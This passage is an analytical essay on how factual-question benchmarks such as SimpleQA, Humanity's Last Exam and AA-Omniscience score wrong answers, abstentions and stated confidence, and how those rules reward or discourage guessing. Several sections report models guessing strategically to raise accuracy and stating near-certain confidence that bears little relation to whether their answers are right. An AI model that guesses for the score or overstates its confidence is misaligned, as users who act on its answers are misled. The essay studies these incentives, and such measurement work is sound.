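An error adds 2 to the bottom of the fraction and an abstention adds 1, so errors do cost more. To see how much more, suppose a model attempts one question that it would otherwise have skipped, with a probability *p* of being right. Call the bottom of the fraction *D*. It rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, because the question moves from *n* to either *c* or *i*. The top rises by 2 if the answer is right and by nothing if it is wrong, so by 2*p* on average. The attempt therefore raises the expected score when

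(2*c* + 2*p*) / (*D* + 1) > 2*c* / *D*,

which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*D*. Since F is 2*c*/*D*, this means

*p* > F/2.

The break-even confidence is half the model's current F-score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) had already derived the same relationship for programs that sort items into two classes, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They also showed that an uninformative program gets its best F-score by labeling every item positive. Similarly, a model that is right 30% of the time and can't tell which answers are right would maximize its F-score by attempting every question, although 70% of its answers would be false.

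Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is at least 50% sure. That is true, but it understates the problem. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8%, so it would have gained by guessing at anything above about 22%. A model with an F-score of 10% would gain at anything above 5%. The models that know least thus have the most reason to guess. (Wei and colleagues thank Adam Kalai, later the first author of "Why Language Models Hallucinate", for pointing out this limitation.)

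The F-score works like a deduction of F/(2 − F) points for each wrong answer. That is 0.18 points at an F-score of 30%, a third of a point at 50%, and a full point only for a perfect model. For seven of the eight models in the 2024 paper, this deduction was smaller than the quarter of a point the old SAT took off.

Two of those models show the effect. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, and did not answer the rest. GPT-4o mini got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong. GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers, yet its F-score was slightly higher, at 8.6% against 8.2%.

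Wei and colleagues say that a fixed penalty for wrong answers would close the loophole, but that choosing its size is somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero. All eight gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they would have scored below zero even with a penalty of 1.

Large penalties also make faulty questions distort scores more. If 3 of every 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact would score 97 under binary grading, but only 97 − 27 = 70 with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer. A test with heavy penalties therefore needs a more accurate answer key.

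The 2024 study also tested whether the models could tell when to abstain. When asked to state their confidence, they consistently overstated it. But when the researchers asked each question 100 times, the answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right. Yet o1-preview attempted 91% of the questions and got fewer than half of those right, so its ordinary replies didn't reflect this useful information about its reliability. Getting that information by asking 100 times takes far more computing than asking once.

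### o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini

In their companion piece of September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to show that one model can be more accurate than another and still make more errors. They compared two small OpenAI models, using figures from GPT-5's *system card*, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Both models are now old, so the figures are of historical interest.

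The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

With an error penalty of *k*, the newer model scores 22 − 26*k* per 100 questions and the older one 24 − 75*k*. The newer model wins when 49*k* > 2, or when *k* is above about 0.04. Deducting a single point for every 24 wrong answers would therefore be enough to reverse the ranking. The table adds a program that always abstains:

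| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (no penalty) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 (net score) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |
| F-score | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

The F-score puts the newer model first, as Kalai and colleagues would want. But it can never fall below zero, so it ranks both models above the program that always abstains, while the net score ranks both below. Getting 22 right answers may be worth getting 26 wrong ones for someone settling a bet about a football match, but it wouldn't be for someone checking drug doses.

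OpenAI presents the comparison as an example of strategic guessing, which raises both accuracy and errors. The figures fit that account, since o4-mini made 51 more attempts per 100 questions and got only two more right. However, the two models differ in their training and perhaps in what they know, so these figures can't show how o4-mini would have scored if it had abstained more.

### SimpleQA Verified

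In September 2025, Google researchers published *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test. They found that the original had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that some of its reference answers were wrong. They removed questions that shared a source or resembled one another, balanced the topics and kinds of answer, and checked conflicting sources, which helped cut the set to 1,000 questions.

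Removing faulty questions makes a test easier, so they also dropped questions that the leading models of the time all answered correctly. They wanted developers to have room to "hill-climb", the field's term for working to raise a score. They expected developers to work towards the test, which is some evidence that scores influence training, the second step of the argument about grading.

Google's version of the test also changed how the grader treats lists of guesses. A reply that listed three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, without choosing one, was incorrect under OpenAI's instructions but counts as not attempted under Google's. A hedged reply that settles on one wrong answer is still incorrect. Some replies that used to count as errors now count as abstentions, which affects comparisons between the two versions.

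Haas and colleagues kept the F-score as the main measure. The table gives their results for seven of the 13 models they tested, with the net score worked out from their figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
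| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many false answers. GPT-4o ranks above Claude Opus 4 on the F-score but far below it on the net score. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh on the F-score and would have ranked fourth on the net score.

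The F-score would also have rewarded Claude Opus 4 for abstaining less. Its break-even confidence was about 14%. If it had attempted every question it skipped and got 20% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, but it would have given about 52 more false answers per 100 questions.

Google's results for o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini resemble OpenAI's, but o4-mini leads in accuracy by 5.7 points instead of two. Reversing the ranking therefore takes a penalty of about 0.11 per wrong answer instead of 0.04. That is still less than half of the old SAT's deduction, so OpenAI's point holds, though the exact penalty needed depends on the questions.

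Scores have since risen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified right, about 15 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that accurate has an F-score of at least 70%, so its break-even confidence is at least 35%. The F-score therefore discourages guessing more strongly as models improve, although it remains more lenient toward guessing than the net score.

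All these results measure what a model can recall without help. Haas and colleagues found that letting models use tools such as web search gives nearly perfect scores. In a product with search, the best response to an unfamiliar question is often to look up the answer, and SimpleQA doesn't test whether a model does that.

### Telling every model to guess

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the test itself and reports only the share of questions each model gets right, because it finds that easier to interpret than the F-score. Since August 2026, according to its method page, *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI has ended each question with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and adds that wrong answers carry no penalty.

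Epoch AI made the change because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so accuracy reflected caution as much as knowledge. The models that Epoch AI retested after the change declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%.

Epoch AI's method is a sensible way to compare how much models know, for the same reason that rights-only scoring suits the SAT. In a sense it also does what Kalai and colleagues ask, because it tells models how they will be graded, with a break-even confidence of zero. But OpenAI designed SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know", and Epoch AI's version doesn't measure that. Its results also show that a few sentences in the prompt can almost eliminate abstention, so a model's abstention rate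 partly depends on the prompt.

### What developers reported in 2026

Kalai and colleagues complained in 2025 that accuracy-only results dominated both leaderboards and system cards. Practice among the three largest developers is now mixed.

The headline score for FACTS, Google's newer set of factual tests, is still accuracy, averaged across four benchmarks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Ravikumar lists FACTS as an example of scoring that accounts for abstention, but average accuracy gives a declined answer no more credit than a wrong one.

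Anthropic reports the most complete figures of the three. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, uses part of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark covering 41 topics. The card gives the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, as well as the net score. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, so it got at least 57% of the questions right and at most 21.5% wrong.

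Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. It would have looked like an improvement on accuracy alone, but its net score was slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error. Anthropic mentions this in the summary at the front of the card.

OpenAI's reporting has moved away from accuracy and toward error rates. Its GPT-5 system card gave the three-way SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues used. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors. It reports how often the new model makes any factual error in them and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than GPT-5.6 Sol.

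These conversations are closer to real use than trivia questions, and their scoring doesn't reward guessing. But an error rate reported without an accuracy or abstention rate rewards abstaining instead. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect result on both measures, so the figures can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from greater knowledge and how much from making fewer claims.

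## Humanity's Last Exam and scoring the confidence a model states

SimpleQA records whether a model declines to answer. A test can instead ask for an answer to every question, along with the model's confidence in it, and score that confidence. This lets a model admit uncertainty without declining to answer. Under the definition Yona and colleagues use, a wrong answer given with 5% confidence isn't a hallucination.

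The best-known test that asks for a confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues audited.

### How the exam measures confidence

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, released the exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, and range from mathematics to hummingbird anatomy. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's leaderboard page, contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and human experts reviewed only the 13,000 that several leading models got wrong. Models' error rates are therefore much higher on the exam than on ordinary questions, as they are on SimpleQA.

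*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked each model for a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and treated a missing confidence as 100%. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and shows each model's *calibration error* beside it.

The formula for this error comes from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on training image classifiers:

calibration error = √(average of (share right − stated confidence)²).

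To compute the root-mean-square calibration error, evaluators sort the answers by confidence, divide them into groups, and compare the stated confidence in each group with the share of right answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 30 right, and it states 40% confidence on the other 100 and gets 10 right. The gaps are 60 and 30 points. The average of their squares is (3,600 + 900)/2 = 2,250, and the square root of that is about 47. A plain average of the gaps would be 45. The squared version is slightly higher because it gives large gaps more weight.

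### Results from 2025 to late 2026

The first models that Phan and colleagues tested got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors between 73 and 89. In an earlier copy of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy as of 7 August 2025, at 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50. Of the 33 models listed, 28 had a calibration error of 70 or more.

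Both figures have improved a lot. In late November 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Calibration errors among the ten most accurate models ranged from 20 to 57, though the leaderboard had no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone. A model that says 97% on every question and gets 10% right has a calibration error of 87. If its accuracy rises to 46%, its error falls to 51, even though it still says 97% every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in third place, had 46.4% accuracy and an error of 51. Those results are consistent with claiming near-certainty on every question, but they don't prove that it did. The second-place model had almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of only 20, so it can't have claimed near-certainty every time.

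Low calibration error will become easier to achieve as scores rise. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. A model with that accuracy could claim total certainty on every question and still have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points.

Faulty questions push the error the other way. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as confidently wrong, which lowers its accuracy and raises its calibration error. Phan and colleagues put the rate of disagreement among experts at 15.4%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 98 of the 202 physics questions it checked from the exam and attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which presents a corrected version of the exam, also reports that flawed questions bias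 both accuracy and calibration. Some of the overconfidence on the leaderboard is therefore probably not real.

### What calibration error can't tell a user

A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and states 20% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust. The model that Yona and colleagues describe has the same problem.

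Models can lower their calibration error even when the confidences they state are close to random. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., 2025) examines why OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34 on the exam when its predecessor o1 had 83. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and left the answers unchanged. This gave o3 an error of 36, so its own confidences, which were spread almost evenly across the scale and bore no clear relation to whether its answers were right, were not significantly better. Random numbers would have reduced the error to 45 for o1, which was 93% confident on average and right 8% of the time. Han and colleagues point out that as long as models get most of the questions wrong, they can reduce the error just by stating lower confidence.

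Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gives 0% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100 if they are all right.

The measure also depends on the prompt. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, o3 was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 with almost no change in accuracy, although o3 never gave the explanation. Even so, its average confidence was much higher on these problems than the 55% it stated on the exam, so its confidence partly reflected which test was harder.

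### The Brier score

A better way to score a stated probability is to use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best known is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

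Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it can expect from stating different confidences:

| Stated confidence | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Honesty is best here, and the algebra shows that it always is. If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected score is

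*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Once the model has chosen its answer, it cannot change *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is zero when *q* = *p* and grows as *q* moves above or below *p*.

If the grader used the gap itself without squaring it, a model would do best to state 100% confidence whenever its chance of being right was above 50%. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, its expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

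The Brier score also distinguishes between models that calibration error treats as equal. Each model in this table answers 100 questions and gets 20 right:

| What the model states | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 20 questions (18 right), 2.5% on 80 (2 right) | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20% on every question | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% on every question | 30 | 0.25 |
| 95% on every question | 75 | 0.72 |

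The Brier score is the square of the calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the model gets better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Humanity's Last Exam already reports the calibration error. Its evaluators also collect the model's stated confidence in every answer, so they could publish the whole score without asking the models anything new.

A Brier score by itself can't rank models either. A model that always answers wrongly and gives 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, the same as one that always answers correctly and gives 100%. The Brier score needs to be combined with accuracy in some way.

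### An average over every error penalty

Error penalties are a natural way to combine them. Moon notes, citing Schervish (1989) and Ehm and others (2016), that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores that each use a single threshold *t*. Apart from a change of units and a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, each of these is the three-way score with an error penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

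The Brier score shows how the mixture works. Multiplying the three-way scores by 1 − *t* gives a right answer 1 − *t*, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*t*. A grader could then apply every threshold in turn to the model's stated confidence *q*, treating the reply as an answer if *q* is above the threshold and as an abstention otherwise. A model that says 80% counts as answering at a threshold of 0.5, where it gains or loses half a point, and at 0.75, where it gains 0.25 if right and loses 0.75 if wrong. At 0.9 it counts as abstaining and scores 0.

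Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer
- −*q*² for a wrong answer

which is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score. Over a whole test, the average is therefore accuracy minus the Brier score. A model that knows nothing and says 0% now gets 0, and one that knows everything and says 100% gets 1.

This is also why a model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. When a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has a positive expected score at every threshold below 0.6 and a negative one at every threshold above it. If the model states 60%, it counts as answering at exactly the thresholds below 0.6. If it states 90%, it also counts as answering at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where it can expect to lose points.

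The mixture partly avoids the problem Wei and colleagues raised about SimpleQA, that the size of any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because the grader doesn't have to pick one or tell the model what it is. But giving every threshold equal weight is also a choice, and it puts half the weight on thresholds below 50%. The grader of a medical test might prefer to put most of the weight above 90%, which would give a different proper scoring rule.

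### Would it change the leaderboard?

The exam's published accuracy and calibration error can be used to estimate a minimum for accuracy minus the Brier score. The minimum is the square of a model's accuracy minus the square of its calibration error, both as fractions. A model scores this minimum if its confidence is unrelated to which of its answers are right, and higher if its confidence is informative. On the November leaderboard, the minimum is about 0.15 for the first-place model and 0.18 for the second, so their order might reverse. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in third place, it is −0.04, which is worse than the zero a model would get by saying 0% to everything. Only three of the 53 models with both figures have a minimum above zero. The models' actual scores depend on their confidence on individual questions.

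Scale Labs says it wants to emphasize calibration error as an important metric, but its official ranking uses only accuracy, so a model can claim 97% confidence in every guess without losing its place. Other pages that report the results also tend to leave out calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy, with Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, which covers all the company's tests, likewise shows only accuracy for the top models on HLE-Diamond. Developers would have a reason to improve calibration only if a score combining accuracy and confidence decided the ranking. One drawback is that few readers would know what a score of 0.15 means, while 54.8% is easy to understand.

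The other common objection, that people don't talk in percentages, is a weak argument against using them in a test, because a product doesn't have to show them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a court ruling doesn't expect to hear that the answer is 37% likely to be right. When confidence is low, the chatbot can say "I think", search the web or abstain instead. Moon cites work by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which models scored higher when a threshold was applied to their stated confidence after they had answered.

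A more serious worry is that the confidence a model states may have little to do with how it behaves in conversation. Moon asked small open models how likely their answers were to be right, and separately gave them a confidence threshold and let them answer or abstain. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that always acted on its stated confidence would have shown a difference of 100 points. Developers can train models to state better-calibrated confidence, but a model that does well on a test of stated confidence might still answer when its confidence is below the threshold.

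## AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

A test can also directly score a model's choice between answering and abstaining, without asking it to state its confidence. Artificial Analysis launched one such test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It asks short factual questions, as SimpleQA does, but its main score is the net score.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the argument by Kalai and colleagues as their reason for the penalty. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis applied the argument mainly to factual knowledge. The firm said that a model should never make up a fact, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in a task such as programming.

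### Questions, instructions and grades

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Like the makers of SimpleQA, the firm tried each question on existing models to make sure the final set was hard.

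Models answer from memory, without web search. The instructions ask for just the answer and tell a model to say so if it doesn't know or needs more information, because that is better than a wrong answer. They don't give the size of the penalty.

Another language model then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8:

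- *Correct*: "24.8".
- *Partially correct*: "25", which is accurate but not detailed enough.
- *Incorrect*: "28.0".
- *Not attempted*: a reply that the model isn't certain of the value without checking a source.

Under the grader's instructions, a reply that first admits ignorance and then names two possible answers counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. Guesses mentioned this way neither gain nor lose points. A model that gives a software version as 1.5 when the answer is 1.5.0 is marked incorrect, so some of the errors are answers that were nearly right.

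### The index and the hallucination rate

If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and abstains on *a* questions, its score on the Omniscience Index is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

As with any net score, the break-even confidence is 50%. Partially correct answers score the same as abstentions.

Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*:

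*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that weren't correct, so it measures what a model does when it can't give the right answer. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article, wrongly describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers. The same article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of all answers.

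The two measures are linked. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then wrong answers make up *H*(1 − *A*) of all replies, and the index is

100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)).

The table shows the share of wrong answers for six models and the index for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all calculated this way. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The last two models joined the leaderboard after the launch.

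| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku also scored higher than GPT-5, though it got fewer than half as many questions right. Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

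Larger models tended to know more, but they didn't consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leading models on most tests, did well on AA-Omniscience because its hallucination rate was only 51%. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did poorly on AA-Omniscience but scored well on the Intelligence Index, which then consisted of ten other tests. These results are consistent with the idea that how readily a model guesses depends on how developers train it as well as on what it knows, but they don't show which part of training matters.

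The leading model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Someone choosing a model to answer legal questions would learn more from the law score than from the overall index.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro led despite an 88% hallucination rate

Soon after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place with a score of 13 because it answered more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was the same as that of Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

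Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 58%. If it had guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro, its score would have fallen from 10 to about −7. Raising its accuracy from 43% to 54% would then have added about 21 points to the score. For a model that guesses this often, each percentage point of accuracy adds almost two points, because most of the new correct answers replace wrong ones.

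Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40 false answers per 100 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 33. But when they answered, each was right about 57% of the time, not counting partially correct replies.

A penalty of 1 also does little to discourage a model from guessing if it is right more than half the time. Even if Gemini 3 Pro couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong, it would score higher by giving all of them than by giving none. GPT-5 had a much stronger reason to abstain, because more of its answers were wrong than right.

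Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, shows how much Gemini 3 Pro could have gained by abstaining more. It ranked first in a 2026 copy of the standings, with a score of 33 and 55% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was still the most accurate, at 56%. The newer model's score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, a little over half its predecessor's share, and almost none of the gain came from higher accuracy.

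This looks better than the trade-off in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where a model had to withhold half its correct answers to cut errors sharply. But the newer model may also have known more. If so, it could have withheld some correct answers without any drop in accuracy.

### Standings after version 1.1

In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

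Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the official standings, again has different leaders for accuracy and net score:

- **Net score:** Gemini 4 Carbon has 54, Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.
- **Accuracy:** Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68%.
- **Hallucination rate:** Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

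These standings don't yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, the top three models on the overall Intelligence Index in mid-November. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than the 57 that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, but Anthropic used a different selection of questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, or about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but someone who acts on answers without checking would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

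The hallucination rates of Google's models are now far below the 88% of a year earlier. The drop came after AA-Omniscience joined the Intelligence Index, as one would expect if developers respond to scores, but the timing alone can't show that the leaderboard caused it. Google may have had other reasons to make its models more careful, and the new questions could account for part of the difference.

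### What an extra answer does to the Intelligence Index

Few readers look at AA-Omniscience alone. More see the Intelligence Index, which uses accuracy and the hallucination rate but not the net score. In version 5.0.1, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for the *non-hallucination rate* (1 − *H*), the test contributes

10*A* + 5(1 − *H*)

points out of a possible 15. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two parts weights of 8% and 4% in version 4.1, in June, so the test as a whole now counts for more, but the balance between the parts is the same.

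This rule can be stricter than the net score, even though it seems to give accuracy twice the weight of hallucination and so to encourage guessing. Suppose a model attempts one more question, out of *N*, that it would otherwise have skipped.

A right answer adds 10/*N* points through accuracy. However, it also leaves fewer replies that aren't correct, so the model's existing wrong answers make up a larger share of them and its hallucination rate rises. That costs about 5*H*/((1 − *A*)*N*) points. A wrong answer costs 5/((1 − *A*)*N*) points. Putting these together, the attempt raises the expected total if the probability of being right is above

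1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*).

The break-even confidence is one third for a model that always abstains, and it rises with accuracy and the hallucination rate. The table applies the current weights to four cases. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku come from the original questions, so they serve only as an example of a model that knows little.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Points out of 15 | Break-even confidence |
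|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 5.3 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 10.3 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 8.4 | About 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon should therefore answer only when it is at least 58% sure, compared with 50% for the net score. If it attempted ten more of every 100 questions and got three right, it would lose about 0.65 points on the Index. That loss is noticeable near the top of the ranking, where Neon was third in mid-November and only one point ahead of Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

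A flaw in the rule is that a model can lose Index points by answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong. Suppose it abstains on the other ten. If it answered those ten correctly instead, its accuracy would rise to 78%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every reply that wasn't correct would now be a wrong answer. Its contribution to the Index would fall from 8.4 points to 7.8, though it made no new errors. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56.

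Developers are unlikely to train models to withhold answers they know for such a small gain. Still, the hallucination rate is a poor measure to add to accuracy, because it penalizes a model for replacing abstentions with correct answers. Using the net score for all 15 points would avoid this problem.

The weights also limit how much a developer can gain by reducing hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the Index to less hallucination and stronger performance on agentic tasks. Argon scored 53, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the hallucination part still had its June weight of 4%, it directly accounted for at most four of those points.

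### How the penalty affects the ranking

A penalty of 1 is easy to explain, but the test could use a different value. Jackson and colleagues say that a program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 at launch. They regard this as a limitation, although even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

They suggest possibly lowering the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, while one that always abstained would still score 0. The break-even confidence would drop to one third. All six models in the first table would score above zero, so always abstaining would no longer beat any of them.

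A strategy of answering nothing ranked high at launch, perhaps less because of the penalty than because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The size of the penalty also affects which model ranks first. Claude 4.1 Opus beats Grok 4 only if the penalty is above about 0.36. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.1 only if the penalty is above about 0.54, so the two would be almost level at the paper's suggested penalty of 0.5. With a penalty of 3, all six models in the first table would score far below zero, and Claude 4.5 Haiku would rank first with about −50, even though it answers the fewest questions correctly.

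Artificial Analysis has since built a version of the test that doesn't depend on one penalty. Its Decision Index covers *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. One of its six parts is AA-Omniscience-Decision, a set of questions adapted from AA-Omniscience. Each answer scores

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²),

where *p* is the probability the model gave its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is accuracy minus the Brier score, the average over every error penalty, which Artificial Analysis puts on a scale from 0 to 100.

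An answer given a probability of 80% scores 98 if it is right and 18 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given a probability of zero scores 50, the neutral score. Decision models supply a probability for each answer directly, whereas a chatbot would have to state one.

### How far the results apply to other uses

The instructions tell every model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but most people who use a chatbot don't add such a sentence. Epoch AI's results on SimpleQA Verified show that a few words can change how often a model abstains, so a model with a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may guess more often in ordinary use. The instructions also don't mention the penalty of 1 or the break-even of 50%, so a model has to infer how sure it needs to be.

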